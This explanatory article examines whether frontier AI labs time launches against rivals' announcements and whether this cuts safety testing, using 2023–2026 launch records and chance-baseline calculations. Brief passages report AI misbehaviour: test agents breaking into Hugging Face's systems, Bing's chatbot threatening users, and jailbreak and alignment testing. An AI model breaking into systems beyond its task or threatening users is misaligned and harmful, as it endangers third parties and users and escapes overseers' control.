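# The timing of frontier AI model launches around rivals' announcements

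## How a model launch is scheduled and tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta. These rivals often launch models on the same day or on adjacent days. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other. All three were cheaper versions of a flagship model. Both companies' chief executives had called for slower development earlier that month. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, interpreted the timing as a sign of heated rivalry.

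Developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for a tendency to act against instructions. These tests take time, and a company hurrying to match a rival may not allow enough. Whether two launches on the same day are good evidence that a company cut its tests short depends on how companies plan their launches.

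### One model, from training to launch

OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. During training, a developer saves snapshots of a model, known as checkpoints, and its staff start using some of them well before customers do, so the first safety checks come before internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests (tests of whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) that could block a version from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could run Astra widely as a coding agent. OpenAI had reason to be careful because in July, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that company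 policies and outside testers, including METR itself, concentrate too much on the period just before public release.

The next steps a company must take depend on its safety framework, the written rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach this level, then announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it did.

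Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. Its staff then built a second set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. Testers who cannot trust a result have to build another test, which is one reason nobody can fix the length of a testing schedule exactly in advance.

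Because Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI had to add safeguards and test them. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During this work, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. On 1 September, it said a new wave of red-teaming, in which testers or other AI models attack a system to find its weaknesses, was still under way. It launched Astra two days later, and by then it counted new rounds of red-teaming as done.

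On launch day OpenAI published the system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, along with a shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Other developers' cards cover similar ground. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has chapters on training, outside testing and evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers also use cards to report their judgements. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Publication of a card does not mark the end of testing. OpenAI amended the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, once to correct health-related scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

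On the afternoon of 3 September, several outlets published details of Astra from advance briefings while OpenAI's product page still returned an error. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to *Welcome to the AGI era* (Axios, 2026). Launch means the day a model becomes usable by customers or the public, so Astra's launch date is 3 September, although most of its eventual users did not yet have access.

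### Which steps can overlap

Staff can do much of this work before the model is finished. While training is still running, they can write test questions, recruit outside testers, improve the previous model's safeguards, draft the system card, set prices and try out their tests on early checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers look for leading indicators of new capabilities during development. It adds that the right timing depends partly on whether a company could reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files anyone can download.

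Other steps need the near-final model, because further training can change what a model is able and willing to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule: "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the final rounds of safety tests for GPT-5 used the version that customers received. These late steps also have to happen in order, because the company doesn't know which safeguards its framework requires until testers establish what the model can do, and testers can attack the complete system only once the model and safeguards are both in place. OpenAI shortened the sequence for Astra by starting on stronger safeguards when it was still only possible that the model would reach the threshold.

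The testing window is the time between the start of safety tests on a near-final model and its launch. The external evaluator METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and the model launched on 7 August, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with the help of an AI model and only partly checked by hand. But the start of the window can be hard to place for an external evaluator, because the checkpoint it receives may differ from the model that ships. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that a model can change a good deal in the 20 business days before release. Starting earlier allows more testing, but on a version that is less like the released model.

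Governments also influence launch timing. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, receives models before launch under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had cleared them, but this policy was later reversed, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

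Outsiders can see little of how the US government tests frontier models. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it the next month, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its reports on models, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A launch date may therefore reflect a government request or review that appears in no public document.

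### Three ways to time a launch against a rival

Suppose a company begins safety tests on a near-final model on day 1. The tests require 20 working days, so the company plans to launch on day 21, but a rival has an event on day 15. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls 20 working days appropriate for most model evaluations, though Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators often get far less.

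Suppose a company plans to launch a model on day 21, after 20 working days of tests. If it brings the launch forward to day 15, it will have finished only 14 days of tests. If it announces early, presenting the model on day 14 but still releasing it to customers on day 21, it can finish all 20. It can hold back a finished model until a chosen date only if it started testing sooner. For example, if the tests had begun eight working days earlier, they would have ended on day 12, and the company could have held the model back from day 13 to day 15.

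The early start also changes the first case. If the tests ended on day 12 but the company had planned to launch on day 21 to give its sales staff time to prepare, it can bring the launch forward by six days without cutting any testing.

| Response to the rival's event on day 15 | Tests end | Model usable | Test days done before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 20 | day 21 | 20 of 20 |
| Bringing forward, tests unfinished | day 20 | day 15 | 14 of 20 |
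| Announcing early, on day 14 | day 20 | day 21 | 20 of 20 |
| Holding back, after an early start | day 12 | day 15 | 20 of 20 |
| Bringing forward, tests finished | day 12 | day 15 | 20 of 20 |

A schedule change can take time from testing only if it moves the launch earlier and the tests were still running. In the last row, the testing window shrinks from 28 working days to 22 although the company skips nothing, so a shorter measured window does not prove that tests were lost.

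This calendar simplifies reality in two ways. First, a company that knows a rival's date long in advance can plan for 14 days of tests from the start, so testing can be weaker even though no date moves. Second, some days of testing are worth more than others. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tools, which find the obvious weaknesses, and lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. If the six missing days were set aside for that work, the company loses more than 30% of what the tests could have found. It might recover some of the loss by adding staff or by continuing to test after launch.

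### What a day is worth

Press attention is the usual explanation for why companies care about the exact day of a launch. A company that launches just before a rival's event gives reporters something to compare with the rival's news. Nolan's article on the September launches, for example, covered both companies and compared their prices in a table. Customers compare prices too. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune that the two companies were in a price war and that businesses were moving towards the cheaper models.

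The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an independent scorecard that Anthropic and Google both cite. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two models had launched one day apart. If the leader can change within days, a company has little time to advertise being first, and a launch that slips by a week may miss that chance altogether.

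These reasons suggest that a day's difference in launch timing has some value, but they don't measure it. A company that launches alongside a rival has to share the headlines, so it might do better to wait for a quiet week. Quiet weeks are scarce, though. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launched 44 major models between them in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one every seven days, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). A business choosing a supplier for the year also has little reason to care who launched first on a given day.

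### How a company learns its rival's date

Conference dates are the easiest to learn because companies announce them months ahead. The standard example is Google's developer conference, I/O. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model the day before it in May 2024 (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*). Companies also hint at their own launch dates. Two days before the Astra launch, OpenAI said the model would be available "soon".

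Leaks also give some information about upcoming launches. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* traces how a post by an anonymous leaker called "leo" spreads to an account with more than 130,000 followers, and from there to investors and executives. Other accounts find traces of unreleased models by taking apart the companies' software. Sometimes a model appears in public before its launch. Before GPT-4o was released, an unnamed chatbot of about GPT-4's quality appeared on a public benchmarking site, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked about it online. Such clues are better at showing that a launch is near than at showing its exact day, which some people waiting for Astra tried to predict with numerology.

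Reporters and business partners who are briefed by more than one AI company may know several launch dates in advance. Cloud providers have to prepare before they can sell a new model, and some of them compete with its developer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google therefore sells access to a model that competes with its own Gemini, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. External evaluators are in a similar position, since METR and the UK institute test models from several developers. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that evaluators carry knowledge from one company to another, though they mean technical knowledge rather than dates. These connections show only that a company could learn a rival's launch date. Confidentiality agreements presumably cover such dates, and a company's cloud business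 might know one without its model team ever hearing of it.

A company's options for responding to a rival's launch depend on how much notice it gets. With months of notice, it can start testing earlier without cutting any tests. With two days, it can only release a model that is almost ready, and the last tests may not be finished.

### From close launches to less testing

The argument at issue is that companies launch close together, so they are timing their launches against each other, and therefore they run shorter or less thorough safety tests. Either inference could be wrong even if the other is right.

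The launches of 22 September show how the motive and testing steps could each fail. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced cost-conscious business customers and cheap competing models that anyone can download, and OpenAI often follows a flagship with lower-priced versions. Two companies under the same pressure may release similar products at about the same time without watching each other's calendars, in which case the motive step would fail. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had undergone its most rigorous alignment tests to date and that outside groups had evaluated it. This is the company's own account and does not include how many days the testing took, but if it is accurate, the testing step fails for that model even if Anthropic chose the date with OpenAI in mind.

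The two steps also need different evidence. For the motive step, it helps to know how many close launches would happen by chance and what people inside the companies have said about their dates. The testing step needs records of when tests began and ended and what the testers left undone. Even if no launches were close together, rivalry could still have reduced testing, because a company might cut its tests to launch a month before a rival.

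## The record of close launches, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when no rival had a comparable product on the market. Ten weeks later, Google and Microsoft presented chatbots on consecutive days. The table below lists that episode and 14 others up to November 2026.

In several of these episodes, one company presented a model before customers could use it, so the third column gives the time between actual launches. The last column names a reported pressure on the date, or one that anyone could find in a calendar. A dash there means that the table gives none, not that the companies chose their dates independently.

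| Date | What the companies released or presented | Distance between launches | Pressure on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 February 2023 | Google presents Bard; Microsoft opens a preview of chat in Bing | six weeks | Microsoft's press event |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4; Anthropic: Claude | same day | – |
| 15 February 2024 | Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro (limited preview); OpenAI presents Sora | almost ten months | – |
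| 13–14 May 2024 | OpenAI: GPT-4o; Google's I/O conference | one day before the conference | Google's conference |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek: R1; Moonshot AI: Kimi k1.5 | same day | Lunar New Year, 29 January |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1; OpenAI: gpt-oss | same day | – |
| 18 November–11 December 2025 | Google: Gemini 3; Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5; OpenAI: GPT-5.2 | 6 days, then 17 | Gemini 3's success |
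| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6; OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | same day | – |
| 14–16 February 2026 | ByteDance: Doubao 2.0; Alibaba: Qwen3.5 | two days | Lunar New Year, 17 February |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6; Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | same day | US government approval of OpenAI's customers |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1; Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash; OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | one day, then one day | Google's three-week rhythm; OpenAI's work on safeguards |
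| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | hours | price competition |
| 28–30 September 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5; OpenAI's DevDay; Google presents Gemini 4 Argon | 15 days from Sonnet to Argon's wide release | OpenAI's conference |
| 9–10 November 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2; Meta: Muse Ember; Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | same day, then one day | Anthropic's stock listing |
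| 16–18 November 2026 | Alibaba: Qwen4-Max; OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Google: Gemini 4 Neon | one day, then one day | rivals ahead of OpenAI on some benchmarks |

The table includes the launches from Gemini 3 to GPT-5.2 because people often cite them, although they were too far apart to count as close. S&P Global (2026) said Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements. Anthropic could not have built Claude Opus 4.5 in the six days after Gemini 3 appeared, so Google's launch could have influenced Opus 4.5's release date and marketing but hardly the model itself.

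### Bard, Bing and Sora

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard in a blog post on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft held a press event to show a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The order suggests that Google hurried to announce first. Microsoft began giving people access on 7 February, while Google limited Bard to a small group of testers until 21 March, when it opened a waiting list to the public in the United States and Britain. Even if Google rushed the announcement, it had six more weeks to work on the product before that public release.

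In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google's timing was more suspicious than Microsoft's, but Microsoft had more serious trouble with its chatbot. In long conversations it threatened some users and told a reporter it loved him, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

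On 14 March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and Anthropic opened its Claude models to business customers. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so Bing's users had already had a version of the model for five weeks. Companies such as Quora and Notion had been trying Claude for months.

The gap between presentation and launch was much longer for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave some developers and businesses a preview. OpenAI showed the first Sora videos the same day and took much of the attention. Only safety testers and a few artists could use Sora then, and the public launch came on 9 December. If OpenAI picked 15 February to overshadow Google, the choice did not shorten Sora's testing. Sora also isn't a general-purpose model, so this would not count as a close launch of frontier models even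 if both products had gone on sale that day.

### Releases around Lunar New Year

Chinese developers tend to release models in the weeks before Lunar New Year, when most offices close for a week or more. Teams that want to launch before the break share the same deadline, and people on holiday have time to try a new chatbot. Two companies could therefore launch in the same fortnight without knowing each other's plans.

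Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which set off a fall of $589 billion in market value in January 2025, started a pattern of "culturally synchronized" releases that culminated in a wave around Lunar New Year 2026. R1's success could explain the 2026 wave, when ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 three days before the holiday and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on its eve. But it can't explain why Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, a week before the markets reacted. Companies were probably already trying to release models before the holiday, and DeepSeek's success gave others a further reason to do so.

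A shared holiday doesn't rule out rivalry. Two days after the market fall, Alibaba released another model, Qwen2.5-Max, on the first day of the 2025 holiday, when its staff would normally have been at home. That looks much more like a response to DeepSeek than like a team finishing before the break. But companies know the date of Lunar New Year years in advance and can start their tests early enough to finish by then, so a cluster of launches around the holiday is weak evidence that anyone cut testing short.

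### 9 July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol, on the same Thursday that Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. US officials may have influenced OpenAI's date, since the Trump administration had asked in June for a staggered release with approval for each customer. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* opened with the remark that the only important question about a new model lately had been whether the administration would let anyone use it.

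A columnist's passing remark doesn't establish when the government cleared GPT-5.6, or whether Muse Spark went through a similar review. A requirement to approve customers one at a time would delay wide access and could set the earliest possible launch date, but OpenAI could still choose any later day. On 9 July OpenAI also added an agent called ChatGPT Work, merged its coding tool Codex into the desktop app and retired its Atlas browser, and it had released a new voice model earlier that week. A company with so many products tied to one day would find it awkward to move the date at short notice, whether in response to a rival or for another reason.

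If officials did settle OpenAI's date, only Meta could have arranged the coincidence, and it is hard to see why it would have wanted to. Meta was trying to catch up, and it shared its launch day with a stronger product. Platformer gave its first and longest item to OpenAI and quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who thought that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable had opened a large gap over all other models. The overlap seems more likely to have been accidental, although Meta may have misjudged how much attention it would get.

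Anthropic's apparent response to the launch was a change to its subscriptions, not a new model. The company had planned to remove Claude Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage. It then announced that from 20 July the model would stay in its more expensive plans, at half the usual limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, inferred that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol caused the change, and noted that concern about computing capacity had been behind the original plan. If he is right, a rival's launch changed Anthropic's pricing within two weeks, an effect that a list of launch dates would not include.

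### 1 to 3 September 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models on three consecutive days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September, and it was on sale through Amazon's cloud the same day, according to AWS (2026). Its more restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.1, went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic kept the base price but charged 75% less for re-reading material that the model had already processed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested this could be a new playbook, in which a company has to release tools and fixes for customers' complaints along with a more intelligent model.

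Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash the next day. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer pages, recorded the new model page at 16:03 UTC. GPT-6 Astra followed on the afternoon of 3 September.

Google's 2 September launch date can be explained without reference to its rivals. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* described the model as the company's third Flash release in six weeks, and its predecessor had come out three weeks earlier. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* also noted that Google had been releasing a Flash model every three weeks since late July. Someone who had noticed the interval in August could have predicted the date without knowing anything about Anthropic or OpenAI. But three releases give only two intervals, which is thin evidence for a fixed schedule, and the list of 2026 releases that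 Amar Ujala published in November included no later Flash model from Google.

Thurrott suggested that the regular Flash releases also gave Google more time to finish its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had announced in May but still not released. Shao (2026) wrote about the missing model in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, published on the day OpenAI launched Astra. A company in Google's position has reason to release something every few weeks whatever its rivals do.

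OpenAI's date depended at least partly on its own safety work, which had delayed parts of the release over several weeks. A company that cared only about beating Anthropic would not have waited that long. But OpenAI considered its last red-teaming complete two days after Fable 5.1 came out, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have allowed more time in a week without a rival launch. It also announced Astra's "Critical" rating on Anthropic's launch day.

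The two flagship models launched two days apart, so they don't count as close to each other. Each counts as a close launch only because Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller, cheaper model, on the day between them. If Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't capable enough to be a frontier model, the busiest three days of the summer contain no close launches.

### 28 to 30 September 2026

OpenAI held DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day before, and Google presented Gemini 4 Argon the day after. Amar Ujala counted OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol among the September releases. GPT-6 Sol had come out on 22 September, so its successor must have appeared in the last eight days of the month.

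Rivals could plan around DevDay's date, so deliberate timing is easier to suspect there than on 9 July. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it promised that Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 would follow "in the coming weeks", according to Gulf News' *Rival AI labs roll out cheaper, faster models*. Sonnet 5.5 came six days later, on the eve of DevDay. Anthropic may have held back a finished model for that date, or it may have brought the launch forward. It may also have been spacing out the members of one family, as OpenAI had done with Astra and its cheaper versions. The promise fits any of these explanations. If the model was already finished on 22 September, though, launching it on the eve of DevDay would not have shortened its testing.

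Argon's date depends on what counts as a launch. Google gave restricted access to the model on 30 September and released it widely on 13 October, according to TecAdmin. Its next flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to a group of cybersecurity defenders on 28 October, according to NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026), and Google opened it to paying customers on 10 November. Both wide releases came 13 days after the restricted ones. NewsBricks said Google rolled Carbon out gradually to gather feedback and strengthen safeguards before giving more people access.

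If launches are dated by restricted release, Argon launched the day after DevDay, and Carbon launched on 28 October, 12 days before Anthropic's next flagship. If they are dated by wide release, Argon falls outside the September cluster, and Carbon launched one day after Anthropic's flagship. Each rule makes one of Google's two launches look close to a rival's, but using the restricted date for Argon and the wide date for Carbon makes both look close.

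### November 2026

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described a faster and cheaper model, with a version for approved organisations that has weaker restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Google's announcement that Carbon was widely available, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), is timestamped 16:00 UTC on 10 November. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) covered Fable 5.2 at 3:20 pm US Eastern time on 9 November, so the launches were at least 19 hours apart.

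Anthropic could have guessed Google's date by adding 13 days to the date of Carbon's restricted release, though it would have had only Argon as a precedent. It also had other reasons to launch that week. It was about to sell shares, and would have wanted to show investors its best product whatever Google was doing. Moise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2* that the model arrived while the company was strengthening its position ahead of its stock listing. Anthropic completed the listing the following week at $83 a share, in an offering worth about $93.5 billion, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

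Meta released Muse Ember on the same day as Fable 5.2, but the two products barely compete. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported that Meta called Ember its smallest and most efficient model, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much. Meta compared Ember with Anthropic's and OpenAI's cheapest models and had little reason to time its release against a flagship.

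A week later, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. TecAdmin described OpenAI's models as its answer to Anthropic and Google. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives this some support, since Fable 5.2 had passed the previous Astra on some coding benchmarks and Carbon had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index. The new Astra did not retake the lead on that index, scoring 62 to Carbon's 60 and Fable 5.2's 65.

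OpenAI paid attention to Fable 5.2 during those eight days. Its announcement claimed a score 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. Those figures leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable, so somebody must have run the test after 9 November. Anthropic had also cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI cut Astra to the same prices on 17 November.

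A company can change a price or a comparison chart in the last few days before a launch without affecting safety tests. The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra would show the same signs of rivalry if OpenAI had fixed the 17 November date months earlier, so those signs are not evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing.

### Launches with no rival nearby

The table includes only cases where someone noticed that two companies had launched close together. Reporters rarely write about the timing of a launch when no rival launched that week, and a company that moves its date to avoid a rival creates no close launch to report. The table therefore can't show what share of launches fall close to a rival's, which would require a list of all launches.

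Amar Ujala counted 44 models in 2026, of which 14 were from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The article names all 25 of the OpenAI and Google models, and 12 of those are missing from the table, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from the spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro and most of Google's Flash models. Some may have launched alongside a rival's model without drawing comment. TecAdmin listed no rival launch alongside Gemini 4 Hydrogen, although Google released it on 12 November, in the middle of one of the busiest fortnights of the year.

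The full count covers only four American companies, so it misses every Chinese release and those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, any of which could have come close to a launch in the count. It also counts versions separately. GPT-5.6 counts as three models, though all three launched on the same day, and OpenAI's 14 models came out on at most ten days.

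## How many launches would coincide by chance

At the 2026 pace of launches, some would fall close together even if AI companies chose their dates independently. The number of close launches expected in that case is the chance baseline. Judging whether 15 episodes in four years is a lot requires this baseline.

### From a launch rate to a probability

Suppose OpenAI launches a model on a Wednesday. Its rivals together average r launches a day, where r is a fraction such as one quarter, and they pay no attention to OpenAI's plans. If the day is divided into n equal moments, a rival launch falls in any one of them with probability r/n, so the chance that no rival launches that day is (1 − r/n)^n. As the moments get shorter, this approaches exp(−r), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −r.

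A rival's launch counts as close if it falls on the Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The probability that no rival launches on any of these days is exp(−r) × exp(−r) × exp(−r), or exp(−3r), so the probability of at least one close launch is 1 − exp(−3r).

The result depends heavily on r, which has changed a lot. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives one release every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025, based on a public tracker of 223 language-model releases by ten labs. The report is machine-generated, and Keenable says it did not review it. With one rival launch every 17 days, 3r is 0.176 and the chance of a close launch is 16%. With one every 4 days, 3r is 0.75 and the chance is 53%. For a launch on exactly the same day, the exponent is r instead of 3r.

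| Pace of rival launches | Rival within one day either side | Rival on the same day | Rival on the same day, if all launch on weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 17 days | 16% | 6% | 8% |
| One every 4 days | 53% | 22% | 30% |

The last column accounts for companies rarely launching at weekends. If all launches fall on weekdays, the rate on each weekday is 7/5 of r, and the 22% becomes 1 − exp(−0.35), or 30%.

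Companies also favour particular weekdays. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a dated list of the models it has scored since January 2023. On that list, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 47 launch days up to 13 August 2026. None is at a weekend, and 35 are Tuesdays or Thursdays. At the faster pace, two companies with these habits would share a launch day about 40% of the time without coordinating.

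These probabilities are for a single launch. Even at the 2023 pace, a company with ten launches in a year would have a 44% chance of sharing at least one date with a rival. The expected number of close pairs also grows with the square of the number of launches, because every launch can pair with every other. Keenable's source tracker has 21 releases in 2023 and 84 in 2025. If those dates were random, we would expect about two pairs of releases within a day of each other in 2023 and about 29 in 2025. Eight of the 15 episodes in the record of close launches date from 2026, which is roughly what we would expect from the faster pace alone.

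Two corrections lower the baseline. First, r should cover only rivals, but the tracker's pace includes the launching company's own models. OpenAI made 63 of the 223 releases. If it had the same share in 2025, the chance that an OpenAI launch had a rival launch within a day would fall from 50% to 39%. Second, the formula should use the number of launch days, not the number of models. OpenAI launched its 42 models on Epoch AI's list on only 27 days.

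### Which models count

The measured pace of launches depends on which list is used. The table below applies the same formula to six lists, using each list's overall pace, so every percentage is somewhat too high for the reason just given.

| List | What it includes | Average gap | Chance of another launch within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | 55 releases by ten labs, January to July 2026 | 3.9 days | 54% |
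| Amar Ujala | 44 models by four American companies, January to mid-November 2026 | 7.3 days | 34% |
| GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* | 375 releases by four companies, June 2018 to May 2026 | 7.8 days | 32% |
| Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* | 29 release events from five leading developers | about 26 days | 11% |
| SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) | 44 flagships and major versions by five labs, 2023 to mid-2026 | 29 days | 10% |
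| Epoch AI | 18 models that took the lead on its Capabilities Index, March 2023 to June 2026 | 70 days | 4% |

The lists use different selection rules. The tracker behind Keenable's report covers public language models and leaves out image, audio and video models, fine-tuned versions and research checkpoints. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, collected its releases to study how often companies delay models in Europe. GovAI counted more releases from four companies than the tracker did from ten over nearly the same period, so its list presumably includes many more versions of each model. GovAI's average also understates the recent pace because it includes releases since 2018, when companies released far fewer models.

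Borri and colleagues studied whether the share prices of companies with more exposure to AI use react to new models. They built their calendar by hand from model cards, company blog posts and developer announcements. They treated Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the leading developers and made a separate list of 36 events from other companies, keeping only flagships and models that began a new series. The 26-day gap is based on the assumption that the calendar covers the same 108 weeks as their share-price data.

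SwiftAlerts counted only distinct flagship models and major versions, leaving out minor updates so that a company could not raise its total by changing version numbers. By this count, Anthropic had 13 releases, OpenAI 11, Google 8, Meta 7 and DeepSeek 5. In the year to June 2026, the other four companies made 12 such releases, which implies a 9% chance that a given OpenAI launch would fall within a day of one of them. SwiftAlerts counted no Meta releases in that year, although Meta released Muse Spark in April.

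The strictest rule counts only models that set a record. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI marks 23 models as record-setters, but it keeps separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Only 18 of the 23 led the whole index when they came out. Under this rule, coinciding launches by rivals should be rare, and the list has one candidate pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both launched on 5 February 2026.

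Whether that pair counts depends on which edition of the data is used. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, both models beat the previous best, GPT-5.2 Pro, scoring 155.55 and 155.85 against its 154.72. In the data from 1 September 2026, Opus 4.6 scores 154.98 and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.07, so Opus 4.6 misses the record by 0.09 points and no same-day pair remains. That margin is much smaller than the width of the 90% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 153.30 to 156.55.

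Even if the pair counts, it isn't strong evidence. The 18 record-setters form 71 pairs from different companies, and their launches span about 845 weekdays. The probability that at least one pair would share a date by chance is about 8%. Adding Opus 4.6 raises that probability to about 10%.

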